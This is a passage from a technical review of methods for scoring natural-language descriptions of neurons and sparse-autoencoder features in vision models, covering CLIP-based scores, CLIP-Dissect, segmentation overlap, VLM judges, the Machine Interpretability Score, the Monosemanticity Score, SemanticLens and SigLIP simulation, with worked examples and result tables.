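An evaluator who uses the CLIP score has to decide whether to give CLIP the whole image or only the region where the component is active. With whole images, a description of the surroundings can get credit. Ferrando and colleagues found that this error arises easily when a model writes the descriptions. They compared descriptions written from top-activating images with descriptions obtained by steering, which adds a feature's direction to the encoder's activations on a blank white image and asks the VLM what the image shows. They examined the 300 features on which the two methods' overlap scores (explained below) differed most. For a VLM called InternVL3, descriptions written from whole images with heatmaps named an animal for 125 features that steering had described as background. When the researchers blacked out the inactive patches, the number fell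 to 19. A judge who sees the whole image could make the same mistake.

Showing only the active region also has drawbacks. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that methods that use only crops tend to miss concepts that belong to a whole scene. They therefore add crops to the probe set alongside the uncropped images and use whichever activate the neuron most. Blacking out patches preserves the region's position and size but produces images unlike most of those CLIP was trained on.

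A third option is to leave the image intact and use CLIP's internal vectors for the active patches. *RA-ClipScore* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, explains that this is risky because CLIP's last attention layer gathers information into one vector for the whole image, which may leave the patch vectors less specific to their positions. Patch vectors from an adapted version that bypasses this step for the patches matched hand-drawn object outlines substantially better than CLIP's original patch vectors.

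The next choice is how many images to score. Zhang and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues both use five, so a single odd image makes up a fifth of the score. Using more brings in lower-ranked images. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images at random from different depths of the ranking and found that their descriptions tended to fit the top 0.1 percent well, but were often only loosely related to images from the top 1 and 5 percent. The fit declined less for colours and other simple properties. It declines partly because a probe set has a limited number of matching images. If the set contains 50 images of herons, even a perfect heron detector has to rank something else 51st. A lower score with more images may therefore reflect the contents of the probe set rather than a fault in the description.

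Finally, the evaluator has to choose whether to score a description on the images that produced it or on new ones. Zhang and colleagues use the same five images to write and score each description. If all five happen to show a fence, a description that mentions the fence will score well, even if the component does not respond to fences. Ferrando and colleagues avoid this by writing descriptions from one set of images and scoring them on the top five from a separate set of 50,000. A coincidence among the original images is unlikely to recur there, though a regular association, such as sheep always standing behind fences, will.

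### How CLIP-Dissect assigns a description

CLIP can also choose the description. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng) takes a list of candidate concepts, such as the 20,000 most common English words, and computes the similarity $P_{xt}$ between every probe image $x$ and every concept $t$. It also records the neuron's mean-pooled activation on every image. The neuron's label is the concept whose similarities best match these activations.

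The result depends heavily on how the method measures the match. Plain cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The best of the four measures that Oikarinen and Weng tried, called SoftWPMI, begins by turning CLIP's similarities into probabilities across the candidate concepts:

$$p(t\mid x)=\frac{\exp(aP_{xt})}{\sum_{t'}\exp(aP_{xt'})}.$$

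It then scores each concept by

$$\sum_{x}\log\Big(1+w(x)\big(p(t\mid x)-1\big)\Big)-\lambda\log p(t).$$

The weight $w(x)$ falls linearly from 0.998 for the neuron's top image to 0.97 for its hundredth, and is 0 for all others. An image with weight 0 adds $\log 1 = 0$, so only the top 100 images count. If CLIP gives a concept almost no probability on one of these, the image adds about $\log(1 - w(x))$. This is −6.2 for the top image and −3.5 for the hundredth, so a mismatch lowers the score less further down the ranking. The last term works like the one in MILAN and penalises concepts that would suit many neurons in the same layer.

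Each neuron in the final layer stands for one of the classes the model was trained to recognise, so its correct label is known. Oikarinen and Weng used the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates and the ImageNet validation images as the probe set. SoftWPMI gave exactly the right name to 95.0 percent of the final-layer neurons of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, compared with 15.9 percent for plain cosine. When they changed the probe set to CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, SoftWPMI's accuracy fell to 46.2 percent.

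A correct description of a neuron can score badly when the probe set lacks images of what the neuron detects. Using CIFAR-100, which contains no birds, as the probe set, CLIP-Dissect still named the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A judge who looked only at how well "heron" fits those pictures would probably reject it.

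The CLIP score is also a poor way to compare CLIP-Dissect with other methods. CLIP-Dissect picks its words by their similarity to the top images in CLIP's space, so it already optimises for something close to the score.

### Comparing assigned names with class names

Exact accuracy gives no credit for near misses and is unfair to methods that can't choose from a list containing the right name. Oikarinen and Weng therefore introduced two softer scores for final-layer neurons, which Bai and colleagues later adopted. Both measure the cosine similarity between text embeddings of the assigned description and the true class name, without using any images. "CLIP cos" uses CLIP's text encoder, and "mpnet cos" uses all-mpnet-base-v2, a sentence encoder trained only on text. The table gives the averages for ResNet-50.

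| Method | Candidate descriptions | CLIP cos | mpnet cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden labels | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | Free text | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

CLIP-Dissect scores best with both encoders, but which method scores worst depends on the encoder. CLIP cos also compresses the differences between scores. In the bottom row, the 95 percent of names that are exactly right each score 1, so the wrong names must average about 0.80 for the overall average to be 0.990. That is higher than the average in the row above. The same calculation for mpnet cos gives about 0.49. The wrong names probably belong to similar classes, but a reader couldn't tell from a score of 0.80 that every name was wrong.

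Cosine similarity scores also compress the difference between methods on ResNet-18, a smaller network trained to classify scenes. For 267 neurons whose class names appear in Broden, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name 58.1 percent of the time and Network Dissection 43.8 percent. The methods differ by about 14 percentage points on this measure, but by only 0.02 in CLIP cos and 0.03 in mpnet cos.

Neither score works for hidden layers, because their neurons have no true name to compare a description with. Training ties each final-layer neuron to a class, but a hidden neuron may respond to a texture, a mixture of unrelated things or something that has no name. A method that does well in the final layer may also fail in other layers. ImageNet classes are mostly nameable objects, which suits CLIP. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early-layer neuron "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and another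 "underwater" when it probably detects blue.

Oikarinen and Weng indirectly tested descriptions of neurons in the last hidden layer. For each image, they took the neuron that contributed most to the network's prediction and guessed the class whose name was most similar to that neuron's description. The guesses were right for 10.3 percent of images with CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, 3.4 percent with Network Dissection's and 2.3 percent with MILAN's. Low accuracy does not necessarily mean the descriptions are poor, because the neuron with the largest contribution often detects something other than the class itself.

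People therefore have to check the descriptions of most hidden neurons against the images. Two evaluators compared CLIP-Dissect's descriptions with ten top-activating images per neuron and scored each pair 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a mismatch. The average was 0.655, ranging from 0.41 to 0.815 across the layers of the two networks. In a larger study, crowdworkers rated their agreement with the descriptions on a scale from 1 to 5. The descriptions averaged 3.57 and randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, so human ratings need a baseline of mismatched descriptions as much as CLIP's scores do.

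### The overlap score

The CLIP score treats a description as a caption for an image. The overlap score asks whether the component is active at the place where the described thing appears. A segmentation model, which marks the parts of an image that match a phrase, produces one mask, and the component's active patches form the other. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks, averaged over the top-activating images:

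$$\text{overlap}(d)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{|M_{\text{seg}}(x_i,d)\cap M_{\text{act}}(x_i)|}{|M_{\text{seg}}(x_i,d)\cup M_{\text{act}}(x_i)|}.$$

*Network Dissection* used the same ratio with human labels. With a segmentation model instead, the method is not limited to a fixed list of concepts, but the model's mistakes affect the score.

Suppose a feature is active on the ten patches that show a sheep's head. For the description "sheep", the segmentation model marks 40 patches, including all ten, so the IoU is 10/40 = 0.25. For "sheep's head", it marks 12 patches, nine of them active, so the IoU is 9/13 = 0.69. IoU therefore distinguishes a part from the whole, which can be hard to do by comparing the entire image with the text. But if the segmentation model can't isolate heads and marks the whole animal both times, the better description also gets 0.25.

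Zhang and colleagues calculated both scores on the same images. A small language model first shortened each description to a phrase, such as "train tracks". Two models used together, Grounding DINO and SAM, then found and outlined everything in the image that matched the phrase. The table shows the results by type of description. Its first column of numbers is the CLIP score on the top-activating images minus the score on random images.

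| Type of description | CLIP score above baseline | Overlap | Overlap on random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.063 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Object | 0.058 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| Part | 0.054 | 0.21 | 0.007 |
| Material | 0.060 | 0.39 | 0.010 |
| Texture | 0.025 | 0.21 | 0.007 |
| Colour | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| All | 0.054 | 0.20 | 0.005 |

The colour descriptions' overlap is low but still 20 times the baseline. This suggests that their very poor CLIP scores are at least partly due to CLIP being unreliable for scoring colour.

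The large ratios in the table are weaker evidence than they appear, because the random-image baseline is easy to beat. In a random image, the described thing is usually absent or the feature is inactive, so the masks rarely overlap. In a top-activating image, both masks may fall on the main object even if the description is wrong. A stricter baseline would segment something else in the same images, such as the grass around the sheep. Low values are also hard to interpret, since Zhang and colleagues found that some descriptions with low overlap still described the active region accurately.

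Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, also used a segmentation model to test GPT-4o's descriptions of neurons in LLaVA, a VLM. They gave every patch inside the mask the value 1 and every other patch 0, then correlated these values with the neuron's true activations. Unlike IoU, which counts all active patches equally, correlation favors a description that locates the strongest response. For example, the earlier photograph of a small dog at the edge of a lawn had the activation map 0, 1, 0, 9. If any activation above zero counts as active, as in Ferrando and colleagues' version of the overlap score, a mask that covers only the fourth patch and a mask that covers only the second both have an IoU of 1/2. Their correlations are 0.99 and −0.23, respectively.

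Both versions need an activation for each position in the image. InstructBLIP, a VLM, represents an image with only 32 vectors, so Zhang and colleagues could report only the CLIP score for it. The same limit applies to any component that has one value for a whole image.

### Multiple choice for a vision-language model

A VLM can judge a description without a map of activations. The simplest approach is to ask it whether the description fits the images. When Zhang and colleagues did this, GPT-4o accepted 89 percent of 600 descriptions, and human experts accepted 75 percent of a sample of 60. The researchers did not report how often GPT-4o or the experts would accept a description of some other feature, so neither figure has a baseline.

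A multiple-choice test has a built-in baseline. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used one in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* to test SAE features from BiomedParse, an image model trained on medical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. The probe images came from 909,873 slices of CT and MRI scans. For each feature, the researchers took the 20 top-activating slices and chose the five that differed most from one another. Each scan has about 490 slices, and choosing varied ones makes it less likely that all five are neighbouring slices of the same scan.

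MedGemma 27B, a medical VLM, then wrote a description from the five images and their metadata, which included scan type, anatomy and patient demographics. A second copy of MedGemma received the same images with five descriptions, the true one and four from other features, and ranked them by fit. The table shows the true description's rank for 100 features per model.

| Model | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Mean rank |
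|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 83 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.26 |
| BiomedParse | 70 | 17 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1.48 |
| Expected by chance | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3.00 |

These results are far above chance, so the descriptions carry information about the images. But the test was easy in two ways. The researchers chose the 100 features whose top images most consistently showed the same few organs, from SAEs with up to 8,192 features, so the results don't apply to a typical feature. They also drew the wrong answers at random, and a judge can rule out "MRI of the brain" for a set of abdominal CT slices without noticing any detail. Choosing among the descriptions of DINOv3's three abdominal CT features would be much harder, but random sampling seldom produces such a choice. If 3 percent of all descriptions closely resembled the true one, only about one test in nine would include any of them.

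A further problem is that MedGemma both writes and judges the descriptions. Wesp and colleagues reply that the two copies ran separately with different prompts, so the task measures general ability to match images with words, not whether the model recognises its own text. The design supports them on this point because MedGemma also wrote the wrong answers, so a preference for its own style would not help it find the right one.

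Using separate runs of MedGemma as writer and judge doesn't remove the errors they share, though. Suppose MedGemma mistakes contrast dye for calcified tissue. The writer will mention calcification, and the judge, looking at the same five images, will see calcification too and choose that description, which the test counts as a success. The score of 83 out of 100 therefore measures how often the judge's choices match the writer's descriptions, and it would equal accuracy only if MedGemma read every image correctly. Nobody compared the descriptions with an expert's reading, so we don't know how much shared errors inflate the score. Wesp and colleagues name expert evaluation as a key next step.

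A judge from another model family would catch some of these errors, but not those that both families make. Giving the judge new top-activating images would expose descriptions based on details that the original five happened to share, but not a consistent misreading of dye. The easiest improvement is to replace the random wrong answers with descriptions of features whose top images look similar. The judge could then succeed only if the correct description captured what distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

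## Scoring retrieved images against each other, without words

A description may score low because the component responds to unrelated things, or because it responds to one thing that the description misses. For example, a neuron that detects a particular mottled texture could retrieve very consistent images and still get a poor CLIP score, because the texture has no common name. An evaluator can separate the two cases by testing whether the images have something in common, without using the description.

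### The two-image task

If a component's top-activating images share something, people should be able to use them to predict its response to new images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on a large scale with a task that Borowski and colleagues had designed. A participant sees nine images that activate a component strongly and nine that activate it weakly, with two new images between them, one of each kind. The participant picks the new image that activates the component more and rates their confidence on a three-point scale. Guessing gives a baseline accuracy of 0.5.

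The study covered 767 components from nine models, and about 30 people judged each component. The participants were paid online workers who first had to pass practice trials. Each then completed 40 real trials, with five obvious ones mixed in to catch anyone not paying attention. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, and 76,000 of those passed all the quality checks.

The researchers tested whether larger models have components that are easier to understand. Their models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and the training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. Scale made no practical difference. People were right about 80 percent of the time for all the models, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The researchers also tried synthetic example images, made by adjusting pixels until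 the component responded strongly. These helped people less than real images did in every model.

The score of 80 percent applies only to the extremes of the ranking. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme new images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Components that were easy to understand in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder ones. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, which suggests that the less extreme images do not reflect a different kind of behaviour. So people can often see what the top images share without being able to predict how the component responds to most other images.

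### The Machine Interpretability Score

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 components this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model fine-tuned to match people's judgments of how similar two images are.

The automated version uses the same layout. Let $E^+$ be the nine strongly activating examples, $E^-$ the nine weakly activating ones, and $f$ the DreamSim similarity. For each new image $q$, the method computes how much closer it is to the strong examples than to the weak ones:

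$$\Delta(q)=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{e\in E^+}f(q,e)-\frac{1}{9}\sum_{e\in E^-}f(q,e).$$

It then compares the strongly activating new image $q^+$ with the weakly activating one $q^-$ and turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)}{\alpha}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks. The only number the researchers fitted was $\alpha$, which they set to 0.16 using the human scores of 5 percent of the components. (It has to act as a divisor. As a multiplier, it would cap $p$ at about 0.65, and the reported scores go up to 0.99.)

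Suppose $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.25 and 0.35. Then $\Delta(q^+)=0.20$, $\Delta(q^-)=-0.10$, and $p=\sigma(0.30/0.16)=0.87$. The method picked the right image but gets 0.87 rather than 1 because the score also reflects how clear the choice was.

The MIS closely matches the human results. Across 14 experimental conditions, which include the nine models and some variations of the task, the average MIS had a correlation of 0.98 with the average human score. For individual components, the correlation was 0.80. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that it could reach only about 0.82, because each human score is based on only about 30 answers and is therefore noisy.

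They also used the MIS to predict how well people would do on components that nobody had tested. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and gave the task to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring components, worse on randomly chosen ones and worst on the low-scoring ones. The correlation between the scores and the human results was 0.85. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the researchers computed the scores before the human data existed.

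Automated scoring made it possible to evaluate more than 70 million components in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with paid participants. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and most of the variation came from how low each model's worst components scored. Models that classified ImageNet images more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human study had found no such relationship for real images, but it covered only nine models.

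Within a network, scores start high, dip in the first fifth of the layers, climb steadily and drop again in the last tenth. Wider layers also tend to score higher, especially convolutional and linear ones. This would be expected if superposition makes components hard to understand, because a wider layer doesn't have to pack as many concepts into each neuron. But width often correlates with other properties, such as depth, so the pattern does not establish the cause.

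The researchers also followed a ResNet-50 through training. The network's average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined while accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The average was already above the chance level of 0.5 before training, apparently because many untrained components respond to colour, so a score above chance is not evidence that a component has learned anything.

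Two features of the task limit what a high MIS means. First, a participant or a similarity model can succeed by recognising what the weakly activating images share, even if the strongly activating ones have little in common. Second, a component can respond to two unrelated things and still score well. For example, roughly half of the strong examples for the neuron that activates on dog faces and cupcakes might show dogs, and the rest cupcakes. If a new dog picture has a similarity of 0.6 to other dogs and 0.2 to everything else, its average similarity is 0.4 to the strong examples and 0.2 to the weak ones. If the other new image has a similarity of 0.2 to everything, $p$ is $\sigma(0.2/0.16)=0.78$. A neuron that responded only to dogs would get 0.92. The mixed neuron's score is lower but still far above chance, and a person would probably have no trouble with the task.

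### The Monosemanticity Score

One can directly test whether a component responds to one kind of thing by comparing the images that activate it with each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) bases its Monosemanticity Score on this comparison. Components differ in how many images they respond to, so no single number of top-activating images suits them all. The score therefore uses every image in the probe set and gives more weight to those with higher activations.

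The first step is to rescale the component's activations $a_n$ so that they run from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde a_n=\frac{a_n-\min_i a_i}{\max_i a_i-\min_i a_i}.$$

An image encoder then supplies a vector for each image, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images $n$ and $m$. The score is the weighted average over all pairs:

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}.$$

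A pair of images counts heavily only if both activate the component strongly. Suppose a component's rescaled activations are 1.0 for a flock of sheep, 0.6 for a cow, 0.2 for a red car and 0 for every other image in the probe set. The similarities below are invented.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep and cow | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.420 |
| Sheep and car | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
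| Cow and car | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| **Total** | **0.92** | | **0.452** |

The score is 0.452/0.92 = 0.49. If the car activated the component as strongly as the sheep did, the weights would be 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6. The score would fall to 0.58/2.2 = 0.26, even with the same images, because the car would then be a main part of what the component responds to.

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers of a large CLIP model and used a separate image encoder, DINOv2, to measure similarity. The best of CLIP's original neurons scored 0.01 in every layer. With an SAE that had no more features than the layer had neurons, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00. A feature could reach that score by activating on two nearly identical photographs, so it doesn't necessarily indicate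 a useful concept.

The contrast between 0.01 and 0.57 also exaggerates the difference between neurons and SAE features. If a component had the same activation on every image, its score would be the average similarity of all the pairs in the probe set, which *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the uniform level. A neuron that is somewhat active on nearly every image scores close to that level, whatever its top images show. For example, if a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on 20 images and 0.5 on the rest of a 50,000-image probe set, the 20 top images form 190 pairs with a weight of 1, while the whole set has about 1.25 billion pairs, most with a weight of 0.25. The top pairs make up less than a millionth of the total weight, so the score would hardly change even if all 20 images showed parrots.

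SAE features are inactive on most images, so their scores depend mainly on the few images that activate them. This helps explain why the MIS, which uses only the ends of the ranking, shows a much smaller benefit from SAEs. Zimmermann and colleagues found no strong benefit in one GoogLeNet layer, where the original channels already averaged 0.91. In a less interpretable layer of ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.85 to 0.92 at best. Sparsity alone can also raise the Monosemanticity Score. On satellite-image features, SAEs with a frozen random decoder exceeded the uniform level by 83 to 87 percent as much as trained SAEs did.

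To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 top-activating images of two components side by side and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, each decided by majority vote among three answers. People chose the component with the higher score 82.8 percent of the time. Agreement was 56.6 percent, barely better than chance, when the scores were less than 0.1 apart, and 100 percent when they were 0.8 to 0.9 apart.

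The overall figure depends on the mix of gaps, which the researchers deliberately spread across the range. In the appendix to the 2025 preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the features of a typical SAE on CLIP's last layer average about 0.2, with a standard deviation of a little under 0.2. Typical comparisons are therefore harder, because many pairs of features from the same SAE will have similar scores. The score is much better at separating the clearest features from the muddled ones than at ranking those in between.

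### SemanticLens

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of comparison within a larger system for inspecting models. SemanticLens takes each component's top-activating images, crops them to the region that matters for the component, and passes the crops through a pretrained model such as CLIP. It then averages the resulting vectors to represent the component. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, about 30 images per component were enough for a stable average.

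Once every component has a vector, a user can search for components as one would search for pictures. The query can be a text or an image. For a text with vector $y$, SemanticLens ranks components by

$$\cos(y,\vartheta_k)-\cos(y_0,\vartheta_k),$$

where $\vartheta_k$ is the vector of component $k$ and $y_0$ is the vector of an empty text template. Subtracting the second term corrects for components that are close to any text at all. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "person" turned up one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin, and a search for "watermark" turned up neurons that respond to text printed over photographs. A search always returns something, even if the model has no component for the query. When it assigns labels, SemanticLens therefore leaves a component unlabelled if no candidate fits better than the empty template.

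The search uses words or reference images, but the system's measures of interpretability need only the top-activating images. By default, they use vectors from DINOv2. The three main measures are:

- **Clarity** is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a component's top images.
- **Similarity** is the cosine similarity between the average vectors of two components.
- **Polysemanticity** splits a component's images into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1.

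Clarity is like the Monosemanticity Score without the weights. If the sheep, the cow and the red car were a component's top three images, its clarity would be (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.30, however strongly the car activated it. There is also a shortcut that avoids comparing every pair. For $n$ images with vectors $u_1,\dots,u_n$ scaled to length 1,

$$\text{clarity}=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\Big\lVert\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\Big\rVert^2-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

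The average of the vectors is long when they point the same way and short when they cancel out.

Polysemanticity measures one possible cause of low clarity. For the neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, one cluster would contain the dogs and the other the cupcakes. If the clusters' sums had a cosine similarity of 0.2, the neuron's polysemanticity would be 0.8. For a neuron that responds only to dog faces, both clusters would contain dogs, and its polysemanticity would be close to 0.

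Dreyer and colleagues tested each measure in a separate study, with over 218 online participants in total. In the clarity study, people rated how easy it was to understand the common theme of a set of images, and chose the clearer of two sets. In the polysemanticity study, they counted the themes in a set of 20 images. The computed measures had correlations above 0.74 with people's answers. The polysemanticity measure predicted the number of themes better than the clarity measure did, which supports keeping them separate.

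In the similarity study, participants saw three sets of ten images, two from the same neuron and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. They were right 85.6 percent of the time. Choosing the two sets with the most similar vectors as the matching pair gave the right answer in over 97 percent of cases. The researchers note that online workers often rush, so more careful people might do better. However, the researchers had already dropped 49 of the 108 sets of responses, from participants who scored below 55 percent or whose confidence rose noticeably with the similarity they reported. Most outliers were probably easy to spot because the neurons in each question were chosen at random. Telling apart two neurons for similar dog breeds would be much harder for both people and models.

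SemanticLens and the MIS give different impressions of which models are easiest to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues found that a more extensively trained ResNet-50 had clearer neurons than the standard version, and that some smaller, less accurate convolutional networks scored poorly. Zimmermann and colleagues found lower scores in more accurate models. Both results could hold, because Dreyer and colleagues looked only at the last layer before the output, where neurons in well-trained models tend to specialise in single classes. But in smaller experiments with 26 classes, they found that longer training reduced clarity. A claim that one model is more interpretable than another therefore needs to specify both the layer and the measure.

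### What counts as similar

All of these automated scores depend on which images the similarity model places close together. Lim and colleagues' retrieval tests showed that colour has little influence on CLIP's similarities. If CLIP supplied the vectors, a component that responds to red, and whose top-activating images are a tomato, a fire engine and a dress, would therefore get low clarity and a low Monosemanticity Score. Its MIS could also be low. If DreamSim placed a new red image only 0.05 closer to the red examples than to the others, and the other new image equally close to both sets, $p$ would be $\sigma(0.05/0.16)=0.58$, close to guessing, although a person who noticed the colour would get every question right.

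High average agreement with people doesn't rule this out. If only a few percent of a study's components respond to colour, the score can be wrong about all of them and still correlate well with human judgment overall. Similarly, Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that clarity is low when a concept is very abstract and its examples look unrelated at first glance.

The choice of encoder also changes the scale of the scores. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured the average cosine similarity between images in three encoders. It was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP, whose vectors are bunched together in one part of the space. The Monosemanticity Score followed the same order, with CLIP giving the highest values in every setup. In the preprint by Pach and colleagues, the original neurons of CLIP's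 last layer average 0.0135 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. For one SAE on that layer, the averages are 0.23 and 0.62. A reader who compared the neurons' CLIP score of 0.48 with the SAE's DINOv2 score of 0.23 might conclude that the neurons were far more coherent, although the SAE scores higher with both encoders.

Subtracting the uniform level removes most of this offset, but it doesn't change which images the encoder represents as similar. That may not matter much for typical components, since people in the preprint agreed with the DINOv2 and CLIP versions of the score about equally often. Differences between encoders are more likely to affect unusual components, which are also the ones an evaluator has the most reason to score without words.

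Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no outside encoder. For each image, they list the SAE features that are active above their average level. They then take pairs of images that activate a given feature and divide the number of active features the two images share by the number active in either. If one image activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 1, 2, 3 and 5, the result is 3/5 = 0.6. The average over many pairs is the feature's score. With DINOv3 as the encoder, this score ranked features much as the Monosemanticity Score did, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 setups. With CLIP, the agreement varied more. In some cases where the two scores disagreed, the top-activating images looked mixed despite a relatively high Monosemanticity Score.

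This removes the dependence on an outside encoder but assumes that images that share one concept also share others. The assumption is reasonable for a feature that responds to bird wings, because pictures of wings usually contain beaks and feathers too. But a feature that responds only to red could get a low score, since a tomato, a fire engine and a dress may have no other active features in common.

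## Scoring by predicting the response to other images

To test the prediction claim, an evaluator needs images that were not used to write the description, such as the empty lawn that fits "grass" but barely activates the grass neuron. These images can be real photographs that the evaluator has set aside or new ones that an image generator makes from the description.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network its top-activating images account for. They set each neuron in a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet images. The 100 images with the highest activations, which are all that CLIP-Dissect considers, accounted for 1.5 percent of a neuron's total effect on average. The top tenth of images accounted for 31 percent and the top half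 for 77 percent. The top 100 images are only 0.2 percent of the set, so each matters more than an average image, but most of a neuron's effect comes from images further down the ranking.

### Simulation with SigLIP

In simulation, a judge uses only the description to predict a component's activation on each test image, and the evaluator compares the predictions with the true activations. Researchers first did this for language models, with GPT-4 making the predictions. Oikarinen and Weng adapted the method to images with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. SigLIP learns to judge separately whether each image-text pair matches, rather than to pick the right text from a batch, which suits images that show several things at once.

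The judge estimates the probability that image $x$ shows what description $d$ names:

$$P(d\mid x)=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(T(d)\cdot I(x)+\beta)\big).$$

Here $T$ and $I$ are SigLIP's encoders, and $\sigma$ is the function that the MIS also uses to turn a number into a probability. The researchers chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that the probabilities agreed with the known labels of ImageNet images. The score is the Pearson correlation between the probabilities and the component's activations. For ImageNet models, the researchers computed it over 10,000 test images.

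The grass neuron's mean-pooled activations show what this adds. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Image | Activation | "Grass" | "Grazing animals" | "Animals on grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dog at the edge of a lawn | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Flock of sheep in a meadow | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cow in a field | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Empty lawn | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
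| **Correlation** | | **0.67** | **0.84** | **0.87** |

All three descriptions fit the top two images equally well. The lawn image lowers the score of "grass" and the dog image lowers the score of "grazing animals", so the correct description scores highest.

Oikarinen and Weng scored existing descriptions this way, along with a new kind they call a linear explanation. It describes a neuron with up to ten weighted concepts $c_i$ and predicts its activation as $\sum_i w_iP(c_i\mid x)$. The concepts come either from the dataset's labels or from a longer list that a second, smaller SigLIP model matches to the images. The table gives average correlations for neurons near the end of each network.

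| Model | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear (labels) | Linear (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, scenes | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16, small images | – | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The existing descriptions predicted activations poorly. At a correlation of 0.19, the predictions account for less than 4 percent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Scores were even lower in earlier layers, partly because this judge takes only whole images as input and can't predict where in an image a neuron is active.

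However, a description can be right about the top-activating images and still have a low correlation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on 50 of the 10,000 test images and averages 1 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1. A description that picks out exactly those 50 images has a correlation of only 0.54, because it doesn't predict the variation among the other 9,950. One ResNet-50 neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower levels to dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the top images describe the snow but miss the dogs.

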